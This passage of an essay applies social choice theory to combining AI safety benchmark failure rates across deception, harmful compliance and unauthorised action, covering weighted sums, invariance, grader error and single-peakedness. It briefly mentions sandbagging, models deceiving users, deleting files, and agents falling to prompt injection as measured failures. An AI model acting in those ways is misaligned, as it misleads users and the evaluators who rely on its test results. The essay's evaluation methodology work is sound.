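| Cardinal, not comparable | Own k, own s | On deception, C is halfway between A and B | Dictatorship |
| Comparable levels | Any order-preserving change, shared by all criteria | A's deception score is worse than B's score for harmful compliance | Worst case, or another chosen position |
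| Comparable units | Shared k, own s | B's lead on deception is larger than A's lead on harmful compliance | Weighted sums |
| Comparable levels and units | Shared k, shared s | Both of the statements about levels and leads | Sums, worst cases and some mixtures |
| Separate ratio scales, scores above zero | Own k, no s | A's deception score is three times B's | Weighted products |
| Absolute scale | None | A's deception score is 30 | No restriction from invariance |

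Following d'Aspremont and Gevers, the third column describes each case by the statements that remain meaningful in it. A statement is meaningful if no permitted change can turn it from true to false. The more such statements a scorer accepts, the more rules the scorer can use.

#### Worst cases and sums

A worst-case rule ranks each model by its highest failure rate. To find a model's worst score, the scorer must be able to compare deception with harmful compliance. Applying the same order-preserving change to all criteria never alters which score is worst. Comparable levels also allow a scorer to rank models by their middle or best score. Roberts notes that economists single out the worst case by adding a fairness requirement, under which people who are worse off count for at least as much as those who are better off. A scorer would need a different reason to focus on a model's worst criterion.

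To rank models by their total scores, the scorer has to compare the size of B's lead on deception with the sizes of A's leads on the other two criteria. Adding 50 to every deception score raises each model's total by 50, and doubling every score on every criterion doubles each total, so neither changes the order. But doubling the deception scores alone can change the order, so the criteria must share a unit.

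D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that when units are comparable and levels are not, weighted sums are the only rules left, apart from the treatment of ties. For a group of people, it is natural to then treat everyone alike, which makes the weights equal. There is no similar reason to weight criteria equally, so Sen's framework narrows a scorer's choice to a weighted sum but does not determine the severity weights.

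#### Products and absolute scales

When each score has its own ratio scale, a scorer can multiply a model's scores together, perhaps after raising each to a power as a weight. If the scorer doubles every deception score, each model's product changes by the same factor, so the models' ranking stays the same. Baccelli shows that such rules meet Arrow's remaining conditions when all scores are above zero. Under some further technical restrictions, they are the only rules that do.

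This is surprising because economists classify separate ratio scales as "non-comparable", a misleading label. D'Aspremont and Gevers observe that a fixed zero gives the criteria something in common, and Baccelli points out that ratios are comparable even when units are not. A's deception score is three times B's, while B's score for harmful compliance is four times A's. Saying that the second ratio is larger compares the two criteria, and this comparison holds whatever units each criterion uses.

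On an absolute scale, the invariance condition imposes no restriction, because no re-expression of the numbers counts as harmless. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, treat this as the limiting case in which all the information in the numbers is meaningful. Failure rates seem to be on this scale, since each is a share of counted trials, although a share of trials is not itself an amount of harm. Sen's *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) covers cases between full comparability and none.

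#### From no rule to many

In every row of the table, only a model's scores can affect its place in the ranking. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains that if a rule has an unrestricted domain, obeys independence of irrelevant scores and ties any two models with identical scores, it amounts to a single ranking of all possible sets of scores, such as 1, 30, 1 for A and 4, 10, 2 for B. A scorer who thinks that a company's openness about its testing matters therefore has to enter it as a criterion with its own score.

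Blackorby and Bossert consider richer information the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem, but it does not lead to a single correct rule. Okasha distinguishes Arrow's problem from one raised by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who argued that there is no algorithm for choosing between theories. Kuhn meant that scientists could defend many algorithms and had no neutral way to pick one, whereas under Arrow's conditions there would be none to defend. A scorer who moves from the top of the table to the bottom therefore gains many defensible rules but has no neutral way to choose among them.

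### Roberts on the limits of comparability

Roberts accepts Sen's framework but thinks the usual kinds of comparability allow less than economists suppose. Even when levels and units are both comparable, a rule has to ignore differences that many people would consider important.

Sen's main example becomes a safety problem if its numbers stand for failure rates on two criteria. Suppose a scorer judges a model with rates of 10 and 10 exactly as safe as one with rates of 12 and 6. The second model has the lower total, 18 against 20, so the scorer evidently penalizes unevenness. If levels and units are comparable, doubling every rate and then subtracting 10 supposedly leaves the information unchanged. The first model's rates stay at 10 and 10, the second's become 14 and 2, and the scorer must still call the models equally safe. Halving every original rate and adding 5 likewise requires the scorer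 to judge 10 and 10 exactly as safe as 11 and 8.

In each case, a two-point drop in the better rate offsets each extra point on the worse one. The scorer cannot require a larger drop as the worse rate climbs, or change the trade-off according to the general level of danger. Adding 50 to every rate shows that 60 and 60 must be exactly as safe as 62 and 56, even if the scorer thinks that models this dangerous should be judged differently.

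Roberts also asks what happens if the scorer can rank gaps by size but cannot measure them. When comparing A and B, the scorer would know that B's lead on deception is the largest gap, followed by A's lead on harmful compliance and then A's lead on unauthorised action. This is not enough to tell which option has the higher total. The actual gaps are 20, 3 and 1, so deception outweighs the other two together, but if the gaps were 3.5, 3 and 1, the ranking would be the same and the other two would outweigh deception. Roberts proves that if the ranking of gaps between two options is the only information available for comparing them, the only acceptable rule gives equal weight to two people and ignores everyone else. A ranking is sufficient for two equally weighted criteria because the larger gap always decides.

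His own reply is that it matters why the information is limited. The restrictions stand if a finer comparison would be meaningless, but if it would be meaningful and nobody has measured it, a scorer can try to estimate it. Giving points for places can be seen as such an estimate. Someone who knows only the rank orders has no reason to expect one gap between neighbours to be larger than another, so equal steps are a reasonable guess.

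A tester with failure rates does not need to guess at the gaps in that way. Counting A's deceptive answers requires no information about B or C, and the count gives the size of the gap as well as its rank. But the scorer also needs to know how much a gap matters. If the scorer can judge only which of two gaps is worse, Roberts's result applies in full to that judgement, however precise the failure rates are.

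An absolute scale removes his other complaint, because the scorer may then penalise high rates more steeply. Roberts uses a formula that adds each number to its square and sums the results. Applied to failure rates in percent, it gives a total of 32 both to a model with rates of 1 and 5 percent and to one with rates of 3 and 4 percent. But the formula depends on the unit. If the same rates are stated as failures per thousand trials, they become 10 and 50 for the first model and 30 and 40 for the second, and the totals are no longer tied, at 2,660 and 2,570. A scorer who wants this freedom has to fix a unit and defend the penalty the formula gives in that unit.

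### Baccelli on the supposed choice between two escapes

Social choice theorists long followed Sen in thinking that avoiding Arrow's impossibility required comparisons between people. Most now think there are two ways to avoid it. A rule can use such comparisons, or it can drop independence of irrelevant scores and do without them. Baccelli quotes a 2004 survey in which Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond call the second approach more promising and treat comparability as useful but not essential.

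Points for places are one example of a rule that drops independence. Another is relative utilitarianism, which works from numbers. On each criterion it gives the safest model 0 and the least safe model 1, and places the others in proportion between them. The scorer then adds the results:

| Position within the range (lower is better) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
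| Deception | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unauthorised action | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

A and B tie, and C comes last. The scorer can give each criterion its own unit and zero without affecting the result. If the deception scores become 11, 10 and 10.5, their positions within the range are still 1, 0 and 0.5. The method therefore meets the invariance condition that led to dictatorship in Sen's proof. It avoids dictatorship because C helps set the ranges and so influences the comparison of A with B.

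Baccelli argues that such a method still makes comparisons, although they are not visible in its formal description. The range on unauthorised action is 1.5 points and the range on deception is 20. Rescaling both ranges to length 1 treats one point of unauthorised action as equal to about 13 points of deception. This sets an exchange rate between kinds of failure, as the weights in a weighted sum do. Giving points for places also involves a comparison, since it treats a step of one place as equally important on every criterion. In Baccelli's view, dropping independence helps only because it allows such comparisons.

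Fleurbaey and Hammond anticipated a version of this argument and thought it trivial because, in their view, every method compares something, even the choice of a dictator. Baccelli replies that choosing a dictator compares only names, which non-dictatorship already excludes. He thinks a rule can then compare either welfare itself or other facts about people, such as how many options they rank between two others. Without either comparison, Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorship. Weighted products also count against the idea of a simple choice between two ways to avoid the impossibility, since they keep independence of irrelevant scores and let each criterion have its own unit.

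Baccelli's argument is persuasive for safety scores, where the hidden exchange rate is easy to calculate. But in a weighted sum, the scorer chooses the rate and can be asked to justify it in terms of harm, whereas in relative utilitarianism the rate depends on which models happen to be in the test. C has both the highest rate of harmful compliance and the lowest rate of unauthorised action, so its results affect how much those failures count when a buyer compares A with B. Baccelli does not claim that this makes the method wrong, and he leaves open whether independence is a good condition, but he does show that a scorer who drops independence still has to compare kinds of failure.

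## Are failure rates comparable across kinds of failure?

A scorer who adds failure rates across criteria needs them to share a unit. Each rate is a share of trials, so it measures how often failures happen, but the scorer also wants to know how dangerous they are.

### What a share of trials permits

Model A deceived users in 300 of 1,000 trials and complied with harmful requests in 10 of 1,000, so in these tests it deceived users more often than it complied with harmful requests. This comparison between two criteria is as definite as any comparison within one. Ordinal invariance would let a scorer change A's deception score from 30% to 11%, but doing so would misreport the count.

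Proportions depend on the convention that the whole counts as 1, or 100 percent. Okasha makes the same point about probabilities, which have an absolute scale only once everyone agrees to assign the number 1 to an event that is certain to happen. A tester who reports failures per thousand trials instead of as percentages changes this convention, but the change multiplies every rate on every criterion by ten. A's deception rate stays above its rate of harmful compliance, and the totals still give the order B, C, A.

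The totals also have a plain meaning. Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, quotes Arrow as having no objection to adding up utilities "if there's something to add". Adding quantities requires a way to combine the things being measured. Two rods can be laid end to end to add their lengths, but there is no such way to add a height to a mass. Incidents meet this requirement because a tester can pool two batches of trials and count the failures in both. A's total of 32 is the number of incidents to expect from 100 trials of each kind, compared with 16 for B and 30.5 for C.

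So Arrow's assumption about information does not hold for the test results. They contain more than rank orders, and the extra information allows comparisons between criteria.

### From how often to how bad

Counting incidents gives each one the same weight. A scorer who thinks one unauthorised action, such as deleting a customer's files, matters more than ten lies might count it as 12 incidents, and count each lie or harmful answer as one. The totals would then be 43 for A, 38 for B and 36 for C, so C would now rank as the safest. The failure rates are the same as before. The new order comes from the scorer's judgement about how much harm each kind of failure does, which no test in the table measured.

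A scorer might decline to make that judgement and claim only that, for each kind of failure, a higher rate is more dangerous than a lower one. The failure rates are then exact, but the danger they represent is ordinal and not comparable across criteria. Danger scores of 30, 10 and 20 for deception would be no better supported than 11, 10 and 10.5, which are in the same order. If the scorer also requires the overall order to be the same for both sets of scores, Arrow's theorem applies again, however many trials the tester runs.

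### The argument over scientific theories

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about criteria such as simplicity and accuracy. In 2011 Okasha argued that the available information varies by criterion. Scientists can perhaps rank theories by fruitfulness, but it hardly makes sense to say that one gap between theories is larger than another. Simplicity can sometimes be measured by counting adjustable parameters. The equation y = ax + b has two and y = ax² + bx + c has three, so this measure has an absolute scale.

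If every criterion has an absolute scale, the criteria are comparable, because no permitted change of scale could alter a comparison between them. Even "the accuracy of this theory is less than the simplicity of that one" becomes meaningful. Okasha warns that "meaningful" is a technical term here. A statement is meaningful if permitted changes of scale cannot alter whether it is true, even if nobody has a reason to make it. The example compares two numbers, not the accuracy and simplicity they represent. Comparing failure rates makes slightly more sense, because both are shares of trials, but it still doesn't show which failure is worse.

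His main example shows that a scorer also needs a reason to choose one way of combining scores over another. Bayesians rank theories by multiplying two probabilities: the prior (how probable the theory was before the evidence) and the likelihood (how probable the evidence is if the theory is true). This rule meets weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and independence of irrelevant scores. Suppose one theory has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.9, and a rival has 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying gives 0.09 and 0.12, so the rival ranks higher, while adding gives 1.0 and 0.7, so the first theory does. An absolute scale permits both methods. Bayesians multiply because probability theory shows that the product ranks theories by how probable they are given the evidence. No similar theorem shows how to combine scores for deception and unauthorised action.

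Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, argued that this escape from Arrow's theorem is rarely available. He accepted that criteria would be comparable if each had an absolute scale, but denied that the criteria of science have such scales. For example, when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA, neither theory had parameters to count. Where numbers exist, he thought the choice of measure was a matter of convention. Statisticians usually measure how badly a hypothesis fits the data by adding up its squared errors, but they could use fourth powers instead.

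In his reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha saw "little real disagreement", since he had claimed only that the escape works in some cases. But he rejected Stegenga's claim that two criteria must share a scale before anyone can compare them, because percentage changes are comparable even when each criterion has its own ratio scale.

Okasha also separated the choice of a measure from the choice of a unit, and a small example supports him. Suppose one hypothesis misses three data points by 3, 0 and 0, and another misses each by 2. Summing the squared errors gives 9 and 12, so the first hypothesis fits better. Summing the fourth powers gives 81 and 48, so the second fits better. Changing the unit can't reverse the order, so the two sums must be different measures of fit.

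Safety testers face the same choice when they decide what to count. Suppose each model is tested for deception in 1,000 conversations of ten answers each. Model A tells one lie in each of 300 conversations, while model B lies in every answer of 100 conversations. A deceives in 30 percent of conversations but only 3 percent of answers, while B deceives in 10 percent of both. Both measures are exact proportions on an absolute scale, yet they rank the models in opposite orders.

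Stegenga's main objection, that most criteria have no numbers, does not affect a table made up entirely of failure rates, but another of his objections still applies. He asked what had happened to simplicity, scope and fruitfulness in the Bayesian example. If they help to set the probabilities, someone needs a method for turning several virtues into one number, and Arrow's conditions apply to that method. Similarly, an organisation that publishes one figure for "overall risk" still has to explain how it derived that figure from the separate tests.

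### How a test's difficulty acts as a weight

Failure rates depend on how hard the tester makes the trials, as the AURA-Eval results showed. Suppose a tester replaces the deception test with a milder one, on which every model deceives a tenth as often:

| Failure rate in percent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Deception, milder test | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Unauthorised action | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
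| Total | 5 | 7 | 12.5 |

A moves from last place to first. A scorer who kept the original test and gave deception a severity weight of one tenth would get the same totals. So even when rates are added without weights, whoever wrote the test situations has helped decide how much each kind of failure counts.

A harder test rarely raises every model's rate by the same factor. A's deception rate is already 30 percent, for example, so it could not quadruple. Models also react differently to the same situation. Suppose half of the 1,000 deception trials put the model under pressure to lie, and that A deceived in 50 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, while B deceived in 10 percent of both. If only 100 of the trials had involved pressure, A's rate would have been 14 percent instead of 30, and B's would still have been 10. Changing the severity weight for deception cannot reproduce this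 shift, because the weight multiplies both models' rates by the same factor. With only 100 pressure trials, A and B would tie at 16 points each.

A tester can reduce the arbitrariness by choosing situations in proportion to how often users encounter them. The totals then estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. But a rare, serious failure may never appear in 1,000 ordinary trials, which is one reason to write harder trials.

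### What graders miss

The recorded rate also depends on how many failures the grader notices. A grader can identify a harmful answer by reading it, but to call a false statement deceptive, the grader must also determine whether the model had evidence that the statement was false. Successful sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, looks like a real lack of ability.

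Suppose a grader catches the same share of every model's lies, but nobody knows what that share is. If it is half, the true deception rates are 60, 20 and 40 percent instead of the measured 30, 10 and 20. The rank order stays the same, and A still deceives three times as often as B. But the tester knows the rates only up to an unknown factor, and each criterion has its own. The criteria are therefore on separate ratio scales, where the unknown factors can change a ranking based on the sum of the scores but not one based on their product.

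If the grader catches a larger share of one model's lies than another's, the recorded rates can rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose the recorded deception rates are 30 percent for A and 10 percent for B, and the grader catches 90 percent of A's lies, which are clumsy, but only 25 percent of B's. The true rates are then about 33 percent for A and 40 percent for B, so B is the more deceptive model.

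Graders can also raise false alarms. Let d be the share of real failures that a grader catches and f the share of harmless trials that it wrongly flags. Then

recorded rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate) = f + (d − f) × true rate.

A grader who catches every lie but also flags 5 percent of honest trials would record 30 percent for a model that deceives in 26.3 percent of trials, and 10 percent for one that deceives in 5.3 percent. A fivefold difference in true rates would be recorded as a threefold difference. In general, the recorded rate is f + (d − f) times the true rate, where d is the share of deceptive trials the grader catches and f is the share of honest trials it flags. This formula has the same form as the changes of scale in Sen's proof, with d − f as the multiplier and f as the shift. If both are unknown and differ between criteria, the scorer has cardinal scores without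 comparability. A rule that had to give the same order whatever the multiplier and shift would again have to make one criterion a dictator.

However, testers can obtain the missing information, so under Roberts's distinction the comparison is merely unmeasured, not meaningless. A tester can mix transcripts of known lies and known honest answers into the grader's work, then count how many of each the grader flags. Imperfect detection is therefore a reason to measure the grader's errors, not to discard the failure rates and keep only the rankings.

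### How much of the table is chance

Even a perfect grader sees only a sample of a model's behaviour. C showed 5 unauthorised actions in 1,000 trials and A showed 10. The standard error of a difference measures how much it would typically vary if the tester repeated the test. For two rates p and q, each from n independent trials, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n) = √(0.005 × 0.995/1,000 + 0.01 × 0.99/1,000) ≈ 0.0039,

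or 0.39 percentage points. C's lead is 0.5 points, about 1.3 standard errors. If both models really failed in 0.75 percent of trials, a gap of five or more failures would still appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. To reach two standard errors, a common threshold, the tester would need about 2,400 trials per model, assuming the rates stayed the same.

The circle among the three models depends on this small lead. If a retest gave A 5 failures and C 10, A would beat C on two of the three criteria, and the circle would become a majority order of A, B, C. The totals would barely change, to 31.5 for A, 16 for B and 31 for C, and their order would still be B, C, A. The ranking rule is more sensitive to the retest because it counts a difference of five failures as a full place.

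Totals also have sampling error. In the original results, B leads C by 14.5 points, or about seven standard errors, so its first place is secure. C leads A by only 1.5 points, which is less than one standard error. Severity weights can increase the sampling error. When an unauthorised action counts as 12 lies, C leads B by two points, but the standard error of that lead is about six points, because the weight multiplies the sampling error along with the rate. A scorer who gives most weight to a rare failure therefore needs the most trials for that failure.

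### Grades beside failure rates

Some safety criteria have no failure rate. Experts might grade a model's interpretability as excellent, good or fair, and such grades have only an order. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives the example of surveys in which people rate their own health. Researchers usually code the five grades as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be equally valid.

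Suppose experts grade interpretability as excellent for A, good for B and fair for C, and the scorer adds penalty points to their totals of 32, 16 and 30.5, where lower is better. Penalties of 0, 1 and 2 leave B first with 17 points. Penalties of 0, 20 and 40 put A first, with 32 points against 36 for B and 70.5 for C. Both sets give larger penalties to worse grades.

Stegenga knew of no research on such mixtures, and Okasha pointed him to work by Anna Khmelnitskaya, some of it written with John Weymark. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, prove a version of her theorem. It covers criteria that fall into at least two groups, each with an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, when scores can't be compared between groups. (An interval scale is the cardinal type, with an arbitrary zero and unit.) Suppose a rule has an unrestricted domain, meets weak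 Pareto and independence of irrelevant scores, ties models with identical scores and respects the invariance conditions. If it is also continuous, meaning that tiny changes in scores can't make the result jump, then one group of criteria decides everything and the others have no effect, even as tie-breakers.

For example, suppose there are two criteria, each with its own unit, and higher scores are better. One option scores x on the first criterion and −y on the second, where x and y are positive, and the other option scores zero on both.

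1. Suppose the first option wins. Changing the unit of the first criterion can make x as small as we like, and the option must still win. By continuity, an option with scores of 0 and −y is at least as good as one with two zeros, so a loss on the second criterion does not count.
2. Suppose the first option loses. Shrinking y in the same way shows that an option with scores of x and 0 is no better than one with two zeros, so a gain on the first criterion does not count.
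3. A tie is impossible. Doubling x and halving y would preserve the tie, but it improves both scores, so by weak Pareto the new option must beat the old one.

The argument works only if one score is above zero and another is below it, but failure rates are never negative. The theorem also leaves out absolute scales. Hedden and Nebel give voter turnout as a possible example of such a scale. So the theorem does not directly cover a table of failure rates with one column of grades.

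A similar problem arises when a scorer combines failure rates with grades. Suppose the scorer adds the rates and lets each step up in grade offset a fixed number of extra points, c. Moving from fair to good offsets c points, and moving from good to excellent offsets another c, so moving from fair to excellent offsets 2c. But if grades only rank models, the scorer must treat the lead of excellent over fair exactly like the lead of good over fair, which offsets c. Then 2c equals c, so c is zero and the grades have no effect. If a better grade instead outweighs any number of points, the grades decide every comparison between models with different grades.

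Hedden and Nebel consider two obvious repairs: the scorer could reduce the failure rates to rank orders, which wastes information, or turn the grades into numbers, for instance by replacing each grade with the number of models graded lower, which is arbitrary. A more promising approach starts from what the grades mean. Morreau and Weymark treat a scale as including an interpretation that specifies what earns each grade. If "good" means that engineers can trace most of a model's errors to a cause, the scorer can ask how many failures that ability is worth, and the answer may differ from one step between grades to the next. But this violates the invariance condition for ordinal scores, so the scorer needs a reason to think the condition is mistaken.

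### Does an arbitrary unit justify an invariance condition?

Invariance conditions are usually defended on the grounds that units are arbitrary, so the choice of unit should not affect the result. Sen saw a difficulty in 1977, in a passage that Morreau and Weymark quote. If every welfare score doubles, people may be twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit. Invariance conditions require the same ranking in both cases.

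If every deception score is divided by 20, A's 30 becomes 1.5, B's 10 becomes 0.5 and C's 20 becomes 1. This could happen because the tester switched to a larger unit, in which case the models behave as before and their order should stay the same. It could also happen because the developers retrained the models, which now deceive a twentieth as often. The totals are then 3.5 for A, 6.5 for B and 11.5 for C, and A moves from last place to first because the failure that put it last has almost disappeared. The arbitrariness of units is no reason to ignore that improvement.

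Morreau and Weymark show that two of the usual conditions, invariance and independence of irrelevant scores, can conflict. One policy gives two people welfare levels of 40 and 70, and another gives both 50. Society prefers the first policy because its total is higher. Then everyone's welfare halves, to 20 and 35 under the first policy and 25 each under the second. Society prioritizes the worse off once anyone falls below a certain level, so it now prefers the second policy. If a statistician then halves the unit of measurement, the numbers return to 40 and 70 against 50 and 50. Invariance requires society to keep preferring the second policy, since only the unit has changed, but independence requires it to prefer the first, since the numbers are the same as at the start. Morreau and Weymark solve this by attaching a description of the scale to every table of scores. Independence then applies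 only to tables that use the same scale, and invariance only when nothing but the scale has changed.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, replaces the numbers with the quantities they represent. One of his rules chooses a reference amount for each person, divides each gain or loss by it and adds the results. A scorer could choose 5 points of harmful compliance, 10 of deception and 1 of unauthorised action:

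| Comparison | Harmful compliance | Deception | Unauthorised action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A leads by 3/5 = 0.6 | B leads by 20/10 = 2 | A leads by 1/1 = 1 | B ahead by 0.4 |
| B against C | B leads by 6/5 = 1.2 | B leads by 10/10 = 1 | C leads by 1.5/1 = 1.5 | B ahead by 0.7 |
| A against C | A leads by 9/5 = 1.8 | C leads by 10/10 = 1 | C leads by 0.5/1 = 0.5 | A ahead by 0.3 |

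The order is B, A, C. If the tester reports deception in units twenty times as large, B's lead over A becomes 1 and the reference amount becomes 0.5, so the ratio is still 2. The ranking does not depend on the unit, but it can change when the models actually deceive less, a change the invariance condition would forbid.

Nebel makes the same point about information that is only ordinal. A rule can set a threshold for each criterion and rank models by how many thresholds they meet, breaking ties by a fixed order of criteria. This rule uses only ordinal information, and no single criterion always determines the ranking. He compares it to a collector who accepts only rocks above a certain level on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness. The collector still treats the scale as only ordinal. By the same reasoning, a scorer may give particular grades particular weights.

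Hedden and Nebel use this approach to answer Khmelnitskaya's theorem. They give up the invariance condition rather than claim that different dimensions are comparable. They think it makes no sense to compare how much someone knows with how much pleasure they feel.

The reference amounts above treat 10 points of deception as equal to 1 point of unauthorised action, an exchange rate that is set by the scoring rule rather than measured. Nebel would say that this doesn't make the two failure rates comparable, just as choosing a reference temperature and a reference mass doesn't let us compare how cool one thing is with how heavy another is. Baccelli's point about hidden exchange rates still holds, because the rate affects which system wins. More trials cannot show whether 10 to 1 is correct, so the scorer has to defend it as a judgement about harm.

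Nebel takes seriously another possible defence of invariance conditions. If nobody can tell two situations apart, a rule that ranks the options differently in each gives answers that nobody could know to be right. This argument doesn't work against failure rates, because a tester can distinguish a model that deceives in 30 percent of trials from one that deceives in 1.5 percent by counting. It is stronger against severity weights, because the failure rates would be the same if every lie did twice as much harm. But testers can still estimate the weights, with some uncertainty, using evidence about harm from outside the tests, such as the cost of restoring deleted files or how often people act on a false answer.

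## Must a scoring rule handle every pattern of results?

A scorer who doubts that anyone can defend severity weights may prefer to use only rank orders. Arrow's theorem then applies, but only to rules that must return an order for every logically possible pattern of results. The scorer could drop this condition, called unrestricted domain, and promise an order only for the patterns that testers actually find. A scorer who uses majority counts has to drop it, because a majority count can't order the models when the results form a pattern like the circle among A, B and C. A scorer who adds failure rates can keep the condition, because a sum orders the models whatever the rates are.

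### Rules written before the results

The main argument for the condition is that an organisation fixes the formula for its safety index before anyone has built some of the models it will score. Suppose a regulator announces in January that it will inspect the models that come last in a majority count. If the June results form a circle, no model is last, and the regulator has to invent a new rule after seeing whom it would affect.

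Arrow defended the condition for elections in the same way. Okasha describes a further argument by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. Kolm argues that justifying a choice means explaining what the rule would have chosen if the votes had been different, so even someone who already knows the votes has to consider other cases.

Gordienko and colleagues consider the condition unreasonable for benchmarks because metrics are related in systematic ways. Some rise and fall together, and others trade off, as when a more accurate model takes longer to answer. If the patterns a rule cannot handle never occur, that limitation does no harm.

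### Results that fit on one line

The best-known restriction is single-peakedness: one line of models must suit every criterion, so that each ranks models lower on either side of its best point. Suppose a retest lowers B's rate of unauthorised action from 2 to 0.8 percent and leaves the other rates alone:

| Criterion | Order, safest first |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | A, B, C |
| Deception | B, C, A |
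| Unauthorised action, retest | C, B, A |

These results are single-peaked on the line A, B, C. A scores best on harmful compliance, B on deception and C on unauthorised action. With three models and no ties, results are single-peaked exactly when at least one model is never last, and that model goes in the middle of the line. B is never last here. In the original results, C is last on harmful compliance, A on deception and B on unauthorised action, so no line works. Morreau (2025) makes the same point about Condorcet's three voters in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

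If the number of criteria is odd and there are no ties, there is a short proof of Black's result that single-peaked rankings never produce a majority circle. It starts with any three models X, Y and Z, where Y is between the other two on the line.

1. No criterion ranks Y last of the three.
2. Suppose most criteria put X ahead of Y. Each of them must put Y ahead of Z, since Y is not last.
3. The same majority therefore puts X ahead of Y and Y ahead of Z, so it also puts X ahead of Z. The order is X, Y, Z.
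4. If most criteria put Z ahead of Y, the same reasoning gives the order Z, Y, X.
5. Otherwise Y beats both of the others, and a model that beats both cannot be part of a circle.

After the retest, the majority order is B, C, A. When the results are single-peaked, a majority count also meets Arrow's other conditions, so the theorem no longer rules it out.

### How often benchmark results have this structure

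Gordienko and colleagues looked for this structure in the HELM results for 57 exam subjects. The main analysis uses six metrics, none of which measures safety. Four measure accuracy, and the other two measure the time a model takes and the length of its output.

Besides the circles in 51 subjects, the study found a problem with rules that average a model's places. For each subject, it ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, an addition reversed the order of two models already in the ranking. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2 moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had been ahead of. Adding a model cannot reverse the order of two others under a majority count, because each pair is compared separately. This is why the study examines when majority counts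 are free of circles.

To find out, they combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, giving 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of these (41 percent), the results were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. They also tested two other restrictions that prevent circles when the number of metrics is odd:

- Group separability: any set of models can be split into two groups so that every metric puts one group entirely above the other, though metrics may differ on which group is on top. This held in all subjects in 1,208 settings.
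- Near-agreement: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. This held in all subjects in 461 settings.

At least one of the three restrictions held throughout in 1,620 settings, or 46 percent. However, the four accuracy metrics are close to being copies of one another. They all check whether an answer matches the correct one and differ in how much extra text or variation in format they allow. The picture changes when the metrics measure different things:

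| Three metrics | Single-peaked (percent) | Majority count is transitive (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39 | 99.94 |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79 | 80.84 |

Gordienko and colleagues compared their data with random results, in which each metric orders the models independently and every order is equally likely. With three models and three metrics, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 patterns without ties. In 48 of them, each model is last on one metric, so the other 168 (77.8 percent) are single-peaked. Only 12 patterns are circles.

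| Models compared on three metrics | Single-peaked: HELM | Single-peaked: random | Transitive majority: HELM | Transitive majority: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% | 80.0% | 14.2% |

The real results are clearly more orderly than chance, but the near-copies account for much of the difference. For sets of three metrics, random results would be single-peaked 46.1 percent of the time across the same mix of model sets. Real results for one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics are single-peaked less often, at 39.8 percent. That row most resembles a table of safety criteria, where each column is meant to measure a different kind of failure.

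The study also found that single-peaked results become rarer as the number of models grows, so a published index that passes the test today may fail it after the next few model releases. Even a restriction that held in all 57 subjects could have a 6 percent chance of failing in the next one, based on the study's confidence interval.

The study's advice allows for such failures. A scorer should first test for the three restrictions and, if none holds, check whether the majority order is transitive anyway. If it isn't, the scorer looks for a model that beats every other and, if there is none, reports the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets used to compare simpler machine-learning programs, only 4 datasets met any of the restrictions, but 40 gave a transitive majority order and another 21 had a program that beat all the others.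 The advice is sensible for choosing a model but weaker as a reply to Arrow, because the procedure handles every pattern only by sometimes returning a shortlist instead of a complete order.

### Do safety criteria agree, conflict or neither?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They measured agreement between benchmarks with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks order the models identically, −1 when the orders are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed, but those with the same safety label often did not. Within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many correlations were near zero or negative. A shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Because a word like "bias"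 may cover several different things, Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are bad.

They did find one strong and regular conflict. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on over-refusal, which means turning down harmless ones. This suggests that the models lie on a line from most cautious to most permissive. If two criteria rank the models in exactly opposite orders, they cancel out in every majority comparison, and a third criterion decides each pair. No circle can then arise, but the third criterion is a dictator, so the majority count is still unacceptable. Circles come from milder conflict. In the circle among A, B and C, any two criteria disagree about two of the three pairs and agree about the other.

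Tests of agents show much milder conflict, or no clear relation at all. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 models on four tests of agents and finds overall agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than chance would produce. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models at declining harmful tasks but gave in to every attack in a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on harmful tasks and the safest on prompt injection. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly finds that the rankings of 26 small models vary substantially across three of five safety suites.

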